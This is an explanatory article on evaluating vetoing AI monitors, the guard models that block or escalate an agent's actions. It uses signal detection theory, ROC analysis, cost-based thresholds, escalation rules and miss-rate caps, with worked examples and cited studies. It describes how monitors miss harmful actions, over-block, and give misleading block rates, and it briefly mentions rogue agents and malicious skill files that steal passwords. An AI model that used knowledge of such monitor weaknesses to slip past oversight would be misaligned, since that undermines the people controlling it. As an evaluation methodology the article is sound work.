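# How to tell whether a vetoing AI monitor is cautious or merely miscalibrated

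## What does it mean for a vetoing monitor to err toward caution?

A vetoing monitor is a model that checks what another AI system is about to do and can stop it. Usually it checks the actions of an agent, a language model that runs commands, edits files, sends messages or browses the web on someone's behalf. Other monitors check a user's prompt or a chatbot's answer. Many monitors are guard models, fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, and others are general-purpose models with a written policy in the prompt. No monitor gets every case right, so its developers have to decide which mistakes they would rather have. They often report that they prefer to block too much, and call the result "conservative", "cautious" or "erring on the side of safety". Such a claim can be tested once its meaning is settled, but published work uses these words in at least three ways.

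### From proposal to verdict

The agent proposes an action, the monitor reads it along with some context, and the system runs the action, blocks it, or escalates it to a person or a stronger model. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this step in agents that operate a desktop computer. The monitor receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the interface and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Either of the last two labels blocks the action, and the agent receives a short explanation and can propose another. The run ends after three rejected proposals at the same point.

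Deployed systems tend to have a way to return decisions to a human. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in the user's place, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with restricted permissions, and needed no review. The monitor reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The seven denials are about 1 percent of the actions the monitor reviewed but 0.07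 percent of all actions, so a block rate is hard to interpret without knowing which actions it counts.

Behind the verdict there is often a number. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a configurable guard model, shows a common way of getting one. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and before producing the word it computes a raw value, called a logit, for each candidate. Writing z for these logits, the harm score is

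harm score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

and the system blocks whenever the score reaches a threshold, which the operator can move without retraining anything. The result lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability of harm, though nothing in the formula makes it one. A guard model can rank unsafe items well and still be poorly calibrated, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) points out, meaning that its scores do not match how often harm actually occurs.

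Some monitors produce almost no intermediate scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured a guard model that reasons in text before its verdict, and 99.8 percent of its scores were at zero or one. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 on a monitor like that changes almost none of its verdicts.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Once someone has established which actions were harmful, every decision to block or pass falls into one of four cells.

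| | Monitor blocks | Monitor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | catch | miss |
| Harmless action | false block | correct pass |

The block rate is the share of all actions that the monitor blocks. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. These have different denominators, and what ties them together is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful:

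block rate = base rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate

The base rate also affects what share of the blocks people have to deal with are false alarms. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go rogue during a task, 8.1 percent of the test cases are rogue. A pattern-matching guard catches 86 percent of those but also flags 78 percent of the harmless cases, so 91 percent of its alerts are false. A language model acting as judge misses 4.6 percent of the rogue cases and blocks 5.6 percent of the harmless ones, so about 60 percent of its alerts are correct. If only 2 percent of cases were rogue and both error rates stayed the same, about 26 percent of its alerts would be correct. Base rates in ordinary use may be lower still. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8 percent of roughly a million tool calls (single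 uses of a tool by an agent) were irreversible, and many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, do no harm.

All of this assumes that someone can sort harmful actions from harmless ones, but reviewers can disagree about which are which. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of 125 difficult actions safe, while a cautious reviewer labelled only 45 safe. A monitor that passed exactly those 87 actions would have no misses by the pragmatic reviewer's labels, but it would pass at least 42 actions that the cautious reviewer did not label safe.

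A monitor's false-block rate also depends on whether whole episodes or single actions are labelled benign. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests defences for agents that use tools, reports that the Tool-Guard defence blocked something in 32 benign episodes (2.6 percent). Some of those blocks may have been correct, because an agent can try something unauthorised or skip a required confirmation even in a benign episode. By a stricter count, which includes an episode only if the guard blocks an authorised call and never approves it afterwards, Tool-Guard had no false blocks. A checklist-based guard had 101 such episodes, and 100 of them failed. Labelling each action separately avoids penalising a monitor for stopping a bad step inside an innocent task.

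The word "positive" can mean "blocked" or "admitted". In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) uses the term both ways. For account recovery, a false positive is a hacker whom the system lets in, and for Gmail, it is a good email that lands in the spam folder. To make an account-recovery classifier cautious, Bursztein recommends reducing false positives and accepting more false negatives. Under Anthropic's definitions, the same change would let more dangerous actions through.

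Notation can mislead in the same way. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 for acceptance but calls a rejected harmless answer a false positive. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) scores the probability that an output is safe and raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold, so a higher threshold means more alarms. "Miss" and "false block" are plainer terms, and their meanings stay the same whichever way the score runs.

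### Three claims behind "conservative"

Sometimes "conservative" means only that the threshold is low. This is a fact about a setting, and changing it requires nothing new from the model. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard assigns each response a level, and the normal rule blocks only at level 4. The researchers took predictions they had already saved and rescored them as if level 2 were enough. For the guard's initial version, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 19.63 to 3.18 percent, while over-blocking of benign episodes rose from 3.55 to 14.58 percent. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, use the word in this sense as well. Their guard can execute an action, ask the user or refuse, and its "conservative" setting is a threshold at which no more than 5 percent of the actions that need a question go straight to execution. (The threshold applies to the probability of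 executing, so in their notation the conservative setting is the high one.)

Erring toward caution can also mean that the harm scores themselves run high, as when a monitor gives 0.3 to actions that turn out harmful one time in ten. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this on purpose. It describes a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm can let the others outvote the correct member, whereas the highest estimate is always at least as large as the correct member's. The full proposal weights each theory's estimate by how plausible the theory is given the data, so that a far-fetched theory has less power to block everything. The system then rejects an action when this cautious estimate is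 too high. The bound on harm holds only with some probability, and only if the true theory had some weight at the start.

*Knox* (2026), a safety checker for homes and other spaces full of automated devices, is one-sided in the same way but doesn't use probabilities. By design, it catches every unsafe point in a routine's execution but also raises some false alarms.

Scores can also be too high by accident. In its maximum-security configuration, the agent-security system in *Parallax* (2026) blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions from ordinary software development. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier that labelled file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as prompt injections (planted instructions that hijack an agent) with a confidence of 1.00. Its training data consisted of attack text, which looks different from agent actions. The other four came from a second model that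 lacked the context to work out what a command would do. The paper uses "conservative" only for those four, which seems right, because a confidence of 1.00 in a wrong answer is an error even when the answer is "block".

Those four cases are examples of blocking under doubt, the remaining sense of "caution". Chen and colleagues build it into their "ask" decision, which covers actions that would be acceptable if the user's intent or the target were clearer. Auto mode's classifier prompt has a rule of this type, which Anthropic calls "deliberately conservative". Under this rule, whatever the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

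*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, measures uncertainty separately from harm. Its harm score is the probability of the label "unsafe", and its uncertainty score is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. The guard refuses a prompt if the harm score is at least 0.43, and otherwise sends it to review if the uncertainty score is at least 0.45. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the uncertainty score would have no effect, because any prompt uncertain enough for review would have a harm score between 0.45 and 0.55, and the guard would already refuse it.

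For a two-label monitor, setting a low threshold is nearly the same as blocking when in doubt, provided that doubtful cases get middling scores. But a monitor with a threshold of 0.05 can still give a score of 0.001 to a kind of action that never appeared in its training data, and so allow it.

Some authors use "conservative" for the opposite behaviour. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan call a guardrail named DeAction conservative in assigning the label "unsafe". Its unsafe verdicts were right 82 percent of the time, but it found only 21 percent of the unsafe actions. Schirmer and colleagues use "more conservative threshold" to mean one that raises fewer alarms, because they want to limit false alarms. By contrast, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* applies "purposefully conservative" to the product's default permissions, which ask the user about every file write and every shell command without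 scoring or judging it first. Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review "conservative enough for our security teams" although it approves around 99 percent of what it reviews. Both can be true if nearly everything it reviews is harmless, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether Auto-review is conservative.

### A working definition

A vetoing monitor errs toward caution if it blocks actions when it is unsure whether they are harmful, and if the actions it passes are harmful no more often than their harm scores imply. Escalating an action counts as blocking it here, since the action does not run until someone else has decided.

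If a monitor's harm scores are probabilities, the sum of the scores for the actions it let through is the number of those actions expected to be harmful. For a conservative monitor, the number that were actually harmful does not exceed this sum by more than chance would explain. Scores that are too high are allowed, because they only raise the sum.

Neither condition is enough alone. A monitor with accurate scores and a blocking threshold of 0.9 isn't cautious, because it passes actions scored at 0.8, about four in five of which are harmful. A monitor that blocks every action with a middling score but gives near-zero scores to a whole class of dangerous commands isn't cautious either, because it lets those commands run. A monitor that blocks everything trivially meets both conditions, as it should, since the definition covers caution and not usefulness. The definition also leaves open how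 low the threshold should be, which depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false block.

A monitor that blocks a lot may still fail the condition on passed actions. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39.4 and 57.9 percent of alarms were false across four combinations of dataset and monitor. They also reason that, because safety monitors are "typically conservative", the behaviour these monitors confidently classify as safe supplies reliable examples of safe behaviour. They may be right, and their method starts from passed cases that someone has verified, but the share of false alarms measures errors only among the blocked cases.

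Two invented monitors show how much these can differ. Both review the same 10,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful, a base rate of 2 percent. Monitor A blocks actions with a harm score of 0.05 or above, and monitor B blocks at 0.5 or above. Each gives only a few distinct scores, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Monitor | Harm score | Actions | Harmful among them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
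| A | 0.50 | 200 | 100 | block |
| A | 0.10 | 800 | 80 | block |
| A | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | pass |
| A | 0.00125 | 8,000 | 10 | pass |
| B | 0.97 | 1,000 | 60 | block |
| B | 0.01 | 1,000 | 20 | pass |
| B | 0.001 | 8,000 | 120 | pass |

Both monitors block 1,000 actions, a block rate of 10 percent. Monitor A misses 20 harmful actions, and monitor B misses 140.

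## Why is a high block rate not evidence of caution?

Monitors A and B each block a tenth of the actions they review, yet B lets through seven times as many harmful ones. Signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out a signal from noise, explains the gap. A block rate depends on both how well a monitor distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones and how readily it blocks. A developer can make a monitor block more readily without making it better at recognizing harmful actions.

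### Discrimination and willingness to block

In the standard version of the theory, every action produces some amount of evidence of harm. The amounts for harmless actions form a bell curve, and the amounts for harmful actions form a second bell curve of the same width with a higher average. The monitor blocks every action above a threshold. The curves overlap, so any threshold leads to some mistakes.

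The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination. The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is positive when the monitor needs more evidence than that to block, and negative when it needs less. Both come from two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-block rate)]

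The catch rate is 1 minus the miss rate. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28.

Monitor A catches 180 of the 200 harmful actions (90 percent) and blocks 820 of the 9,800 harmless ones (8.4 percent), which gives a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of about 0.05. Monitor B catches 60 of the harmful actions (30 percent) and blocks 940 of the harmless ones (9.6 percent), which gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.9.

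Monitor A blocks actions that score more than 1.4 standard deviations above the average harmless action, and monitor B blocks those that score more than 1.3 above it. Since 98 percent of all actions are harmless, the block rate depends almost entirely on how many of them are blocked, so the two monitors have similar block rates. But the average harmful action scores 2.7 standard deviations above the average harmless one on A and only 0.8 above it on B, so A blocks most harmful actions and B misses most of them.

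Instructions to be careful mainly affect response bias (c). Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 language models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, and counted a refusal as the equivalent of a block. Average c was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Effects on discriminability (d′) were smaller and less consistent. More explicit prompts with a rule for uncertain cases, such as refusing when unsure, lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ barely changed (2.36 and 2.41). The study tested models refusing requests rather than monitors vetoing actions, and three of the models answered only about 30 requests each. Still, a developer who adds "when in doubt, block" to a monitor's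 prompt should expect it to block more safe actions as well as more unsafe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a monitor is cautious or miscalibrated. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two models with nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely calls it, even when it should, and the other calls it most of the time. The researchers also reversed the question so that "No" meant "go ahead", and found that the apparent reluctance of 4 of 16 models was mostly a preference for the word "No". A monitor that often answers "unsafe" could have a similar preference for that word, and reversing its question would be an easy way to check.

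### Moving along the ROC curve and lifting it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every trade-off that a monitor's scores allow between the catch rate, on the vertical axis, and the false-block rate, on the horizontal axis. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the monitor blocks nothing. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until the curve reaches the top right corner, where the monitor blocks everything. Random blocking follows the diagonal between these corners because it stops the same share of harmful and harmless actions. A useful monitor's curve bulges above the diagonal, toward the top left.

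Changing the threshold slides the monitor along its curve. Only better scores lift the curve, so that the monitor catches more harm at the same false-block rate. The invented monitors have few distinct scores, so their curves have few points:

| Monitor | Threshold | Blocked | Catch rate | False-block rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 200 | 50% | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| A | 0.05 (in use) | 1,000 | 90% | 8.4% | 2.7 | 0.05 |
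| A | 0.01 | 2,000 | 95% | 18.5% | 2.5 | −0.37 |
| B | 0.5 (in use) | 1,000 | 30% | 9.6% | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.01 | 2,000 | 40% | 19.6% | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Changing monitor A's threshold moves its criterion (how readily it blocks) a long way, but its d′ (how well it separates harmful actions from harmless ones) stays roughly constant. It would stay exactly constant if the evidence for harmful and harmless actions followed two bell curves of equal width. With a threshold of 0.5, A blocks 200 actions and catches 100 harmful ones. Monitor B, with a threshold of 0.01, blocks 2,000 actions but catches only 80 harmful ones.

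The area under the curve, or AUROC, measures discrimination as the probability that a random harmful action scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A's is 0.94 and B's is 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. But the area includes false-block rates that no operator would accept. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some detectors had a high AUROC against particular attacks but caught few of them at the strict thresholds a deployed system would need.

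The same experiments show that a monitor's block rate can rise without anyone deciding to make it more careful. The researchers set the threshold for one detector, run on the model Llama 2, so that it would flag 5 percent of harmless prompts from a curated collection. With the same threshold and scoring method, it flagged 23.6 percent of harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

### How much a block says about harm

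The likelihood ratio is the catch rate divided by the false-block rate. It measures how many times as likely the monitor is to block a harmful action as a harmless one, and it is about 10.8 for A, 3.1 for B and 1 for random blocking.

The share of blocks that are justified depends on both this ratio and the base rate. Before a block, the odds that an action is harmful are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A block by A multiplies those odds by 10.8, to 180 to 820, so 18 percent of A's blocks are justified. For B the odds become 60 to 940, so 6 percent are justified. If a fifth of all actions were harmful, the starting odds would be 1 to 4, and the shares would rise to 73 percent for A and 44 percent for B. A test set with many attacks therefore overstates how often either monitor's blocks would be justified when only 2 percent of actions are harmful.

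In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test cases in eleven evaluations. One of their own detectors, which reviews an agent's session after it has finished, had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2 percent of sessions were attacks, only 7.6 percent of its alerts would be correct, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. The detector flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7 percent of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Depending on the mix of the two, between 3.9 and 11.7 percent of its alerts would be correct at the same attack rate.

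The likelihood ratio is useful for interpreting a single block, but it is a poor way to rank monitors because it rises when a monitor blocks less. A's ratio is 5 with a threshold of 0.01 and 49 with a threshold of 0.5, although its scores are identical. Psychologists have argued over the same problem in police line-ups, where for decades they compared procedures by the ratio of correct to false identifications. Rotello and Chen (2016) explain in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* that a procedure can raise that ratio by making witnesses less willing to pick anyone, without helping them tell the guilty from the innocent. The remedy in that field is to compare the rates of correct identifications at the same rate of false ones.

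### When "conservative" means reluctant to block

In signal detection theory, a "conservative" observer is reluctant to report a signal. If the signal is harm, a conservative monitor needs a lot of evidence before it blocks. Monitor B, with a criterion (c) of 0.9, would therefore be called conservative for missing harm, while a monitor that blocks readily would be called "liberal".

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studies a model that judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. The model flagged only 27 percent of the unsafe buildings and never raised a false alarm (c = 1.354, d′ = 1.521). Zhou calls this "overconservative", though few people would call it cautious to send residents back into unsafe buildings. Adding an activation pattern associated with fear to the model's internal processing made it readier to raise an alarm, and it then flagged 75.7 percent of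 the unsafe buildings. However, it also became somewhat worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones, with d′ falling by 0.493. The published figures imply that false alarms rose from none to 10 among the 28 other buildings.

Dong and colleagues treat a good reason to act as the signal, so in their work a conservative model is one that holds back. Developers of vetoing monitors mean something similar by "conservative." Before comparing two values of c, a reader has to check what each study treats as the signal.

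### Comparing monitors at the same block rate

The first test of whether a monitor is cautious is to set the monitors to the same block rate, count the harmful actions each one catches, and compare those counts with those from rules that ignore the actions' content.

| Rule | Blocked | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 1,000 | 180 | 820 |
| Monitor B | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
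| Block 1,000 at random | 1,000 | 20 (on average) | 980 |
| Block everything | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |
| Pass everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A catches nine times as much harm as random blocking at the same rate, and B catches three times as much. A monitor that blocks everything catches all harm, so a catch rate means little without the block rate. Accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare, because passing every action gives the right verdict 98 percent of the time, compared with 91.6 percent for A and 89.2 percent for B.

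Researchers more often match monitors by false-block rate than by overall block rate. The two methods give nearly the same result when few actions are harmful, and an operator can read the overall block rate from logs without labelling anything. A monitor with coarse scores may not be able to hit the chosen rate exactly, so the tester can choose at random among tied actions. For example, to block only 200 actions, B would have to pick from the 1,000 it scores at 0.97, and would catch about 12 harmful ones where A catches 100. Repeating the comparison at several block rates helps because two ROC curves can cross.

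The tester should choose the thresholds on data separate from the test cases. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product, adjusts the product's threshold to match each rival's false-positive rate, and warns that doing this on the test cases slightly inflates the result. The test also needs enough harmful cases. With only ten, B would catch three, and random blocking at the same rate would catch at least three about 7 percent of the time.

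Some real detectors do no better than these simple rules. Abbasi and colleagues trained the detector described above on one benchmark and ran it on another, where it flagged 22.4 percent of the harmless sessions and 22.5 percent of the hijacked ones. That is no better than chance, though an operator who saw only that it stopped more than a fifth of all sessions might have thought it strict. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a language model judged whether an agent had failed at its task, and it called 99 percent of the runs failures. About 90 percent of them were, so its verdicts were mostly right, but calling every run a failure would have done about as well. The probabilities behind its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.433, no better than chance, whereas counting the steps in each run reached 0.716.

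A matched comparison depends only on the order of the scores. If someone halved all of B's harm scores and its threshold, B would block the same actions, so passing this test doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

### Few false alarms from a scanner that rarely fires

A low false-block rate can mislead in the same way. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners for skill files, which are downloadable instructions that teach a coding agent a task. A malicious file can tell the agent to steal passwords or plant a back door in the user's code. The test set contained 1,500 harmless files from public repositories and 150 handmade malicious ones.

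SkillGate, the team's own scanner, searches each file for 530 suspicious patterns and sends the matching passages to a language model to judge. The rival SkillScanner grades its findings by severity and can also have a language model read every file. Both used the same language model.

| Scanner and setting | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files caught |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 1.13% | 76.9% |
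| SkillScanner with language model | 0.73% | 18.0% |
| SkillScanner, high severity or above | 1.27% | 6.7% |
| SkillScanner, informational or above | 86.5% | 82.0% |

SkillScanner with the language model had the fewest false alarms in the table because it flagged only 38 of the 1,650 files, 27 of them malicious. Its likelihood ratio was about 25, more than twice that of monitor A, but it missed over four-fifths of the malicious files. The high-severity setting had close to the same false-alarm rate as SkillGate but caught 10 malicious files, while SkillGate caught about 115. The most sensitive setting did slightly worse than chance, catching 123 malicious files when flagging the same number of files at random would have caught about 129.

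When Yang and colleagues had the language model read whole files with their own prompt, it caught 80.4 percent of the malicious ones and flagged 1.76 percent of the harmless ones. The model therefore wasn't the weak part, and they blame the way SkillScanner ties its verdict to a fixed severity level. They were testing their own product, SkillGate, and its false alarms varied between 7 and 24 over three runs. But they gave SkillScanner with the language model the threshold that worked best on the test set, which favoured SkillScanner in the comparison.

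Kumar and colleagues, who also sell a competing product, report a similar pattern for Microsoft's Azure content filter. Its F1 score, which can range from 0 to 1, was at least 0.995 on four of five collections of harmless prompts. On one collection of attacks it was 0.010, though it was much higher on two others. A filter that passed everything would have scored 1 on all five harmless collections.

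## Where would a cautious decision-maker set the threshold?

Monitor A blocks at a harm score of 0.05 and monitor B at 0.5, and nothing so far shows that either threshold is right. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful action compared with blocking a harmless one. Decision theory gives a way to calculate the threshold from that comparison, provided that a harm score of 0.05 means a 5 percent chance of harm, which needs to be tested separately.

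### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. If the monitor passes the action, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If it blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which is the same as

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 0.05, which is the threshold monitor A uses. Most actions just above this threshold are harmless, but blocking them all still does less expected harm than allowing them. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that declines a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

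Anyone can run the formula backwards to find how much worse a miss would have to be than a false block to justify a given threshold. This works for a deployed product such as Claude Code's auto mode as well as for an invented monitor. B's threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false block, which would be an odd belief for the developer of a safety monitor.

The threshold is easy to confuse with the cost ratio. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, makes accepting a bad loan applicant five times as costly as refusing a good one, and sets the threshold at 1/5. The formula gives 1/6, because the threshold is a probability and odds of one to five equal a probability of 1/6. At a cost ratio of 19 to 1, this mistake hardly matters, because it gives 0.053 instead of 0.05. If the two errors were equally bad, it would give 1 instead of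 0.5, and the monitor would block almost nothing.

Costs can also differ from one action to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses the bank $20 if it is legitimate. Approving a payment loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2 percent of the amount if it is legitimate. By the same reasoning, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15 percent, and a $5,000 payment when it exceeds about 2.3 percent. The stakes of an agent's actions vary at least as much. A single threshold for deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database will be too strict for the file or too lax for the database.

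The right threshold also depends on the base rate of harmful actions. Suppose a guard model's scores are correct for a data set in which half the actions are harmful, and an operator then uses it where only 2 percent are. Elkan derives a formula for converting the scores, assuming that the proportion of harmful actions has changed but not what harmful and harmless actions look like. Here the conversion divides the odds of harm by 49, so an original score of 0.5 now means a 2 percent chance of harm. To block at a true probability of 5 percent, the operator should set the threshold on the original scores at 0.72. Leaving it at 0.05 would mean treating a miss as 931 times as bad as a false block.

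### What each monitor costs

If a false block costs 1 unit and a miss costs 19, the totals for the 10,000 invented actions are as follows.

| Rule | False blocks | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 820 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Monitor B | 940 | 140 | 3,600 |
| Pass everything | 0 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Block everything | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 |

B blocks as many actions as A but saves only 200 units compared with having no monitor. Moving its threshold to 0.05 would change no verdicts, because B gives no scores between 0.01 and 0.97. Moving it to 0.01 would catch 20 more harmful actions but also block 980 more harmless ones, and the total would rise to 4,200.

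A's total loss is lowest at a threshold of 0.05. It would be 2,000 at either 0.5 or 0.01. At this loss ratio, lowering a threshold reduces the total loss as long as more than one in twenty of the newly blocked actions is harmful. Lowering A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 blocks the 800 actions it scores at 0.10, one in ten of which is harmful. Lowering it further to 0.01 also blocks the 1,000 actions it scores at 0.01, and only one in a hundred of those is harmful.

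A's setting results in the lowest loss for any ratio between 9 and 99 to 1, which matters because few developers could defend a ratio of 19 against one of 15 or 30. B results in more loss than having no monitor if the ratio is below about 16 to 1, and more than blocking everything if it is above about 63 to 1.

Sometimes people cannot agree on even a rough ratio. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, note that putting numbers on such costs can be difficult or even immoral, for example in diagnosing severe disease. One workaround they describe is to set the cost ratio equal to the ratio of common to rare cases, which is 49 to 1 for the invented actions. Passing everything and blocking everything then have the same total cost, 9,800 units. This gives a neutral starting point, but the rarity of a harm has no bearing on its severity. (They apply the threshold to the probability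 of the common class, here the harmless one, so in their notation a ratio of 19 to 1 gives 0.95.)

Totals like those in the table work for comparing monitors on the same actions, but they can mislead when the actions differ, as when an operator compares one month with the next. Elkan shows why with a published cost table for loans, in which refusing a good applicant costs 1, approving a bad one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. Both kinds of refusal should cost the same, because a refused loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Elkan compares two groups of four customers whose effects on the bank's assets differ by 8 units, but the difference calculated from the cost table is 6. The cost table still gives the right threshold for refusing a loan, because the threshold depends only on how much worse the wrong decision is than the right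 one for each type of applicant.

### When the monitor can ask someone

Escalation gives the monitor a third choice. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to decide. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any set of losses. The system makes the decision with the lowest expected loss, unless declining has a lower loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that when both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.2, the system declines whenever the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

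Wrongly passing an action and wrongly blocking one cause different losses, so the range of p in which the monitor should escalate is lopsided. The expected loss is 19p for passing and 1 − p for blocking. Escalating has a fixed loss e, which covers the reviewer's time, the delay and the reviewer's own mistakes. Escalating is the best choice when p lies between e/19 and 1 − e. If e is 0.6, the monitor should pass actions below about 0.03, block those above 0.4 and escalate the rest. Monitor A would then block the 200 actions it scores at 0.50 and escalate the 800 it scores at 0.10, and its total loss would fall from 1,200 to 960. If e were 0.95 or more, escalating would never reduce the expected loss, because the better of passing and blocking loses at most 0.95, at p = 0.05.

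The same option would not help Monitor B, because none of its scores fall in the band. But only 6 percent of the actions it scores at 0.97 are harmful, so these are the cases a person should see. Escalating all 1,000 would reduce B's total to 3,260.

Chow's rule therefore depends heavily on accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. It also describes an alternative that uses the ROC curve to choose the two cut-offs that minimise total cost. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

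Timing also matters when a system can stop at any point. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) halt a language model's reasoning when the expected value of continuing falls below the value of a fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. They prove that this does better than never stopping if the value estimates are perfect. It can still do worse than a rule that checks only once, later, because reasoning that looks hopeless early may recover. A monitor that stops an agent at the first doubtful step likewise risks stopping work that would have recovered.

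### Capping the miss rate

An operator who doesn't want to quantify the harm of a miss can set a limit on the miss rate and then look for the lowest false-block rate within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. The "conservative" setting of SAFETY SENTRY is a limit of this kind.

Choosing the threshold so that the observed miss rate equals the limit isn't enough, as Feng and colleagues warn, because the true rate may well be higher. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) proposes an "umbrella algorithm" that leaves a margin for chance and works with any model that produces scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out its steps. For a vetoing monitor they would be:

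1. Set aside n harmful actions that played no part in training, and sort their harm scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the limit on the miss rate and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Both are 10 percent by default.
3. For a threshold at the m-th lowest score, compute the probability of fewer than m misses in n independent tries when each try has a 10 percent chance of being a miss. This bounds the chance that the true miss rate is over the limit.
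4. Use the largest m for which that probability is at most 10 percent.

With 200 harmful actions, m is 15, so the threshold may let through at most 14 of them, or 7 percent. A threshold that let through 20 would have a 56 percent chance of exceeding the limit. With fewer than 22 harmful examples, even the lowest score is too high a threshold to give the required assurance. The calculation assumes that later harmful actions resemble those in the sample.

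If the 200 harmful actions in the running example were such a sample, monitor A would have to lower its threshold to 0.01. It would then miss 10 of them and block 2,000 actions in total. Monitor B gives its lowest score to 120 of the harmful actions, so it could meet the limit only by blocking everything. The protection against misses doesn't depend on how good the scoring model is, but a better model produces fewer false blocks.

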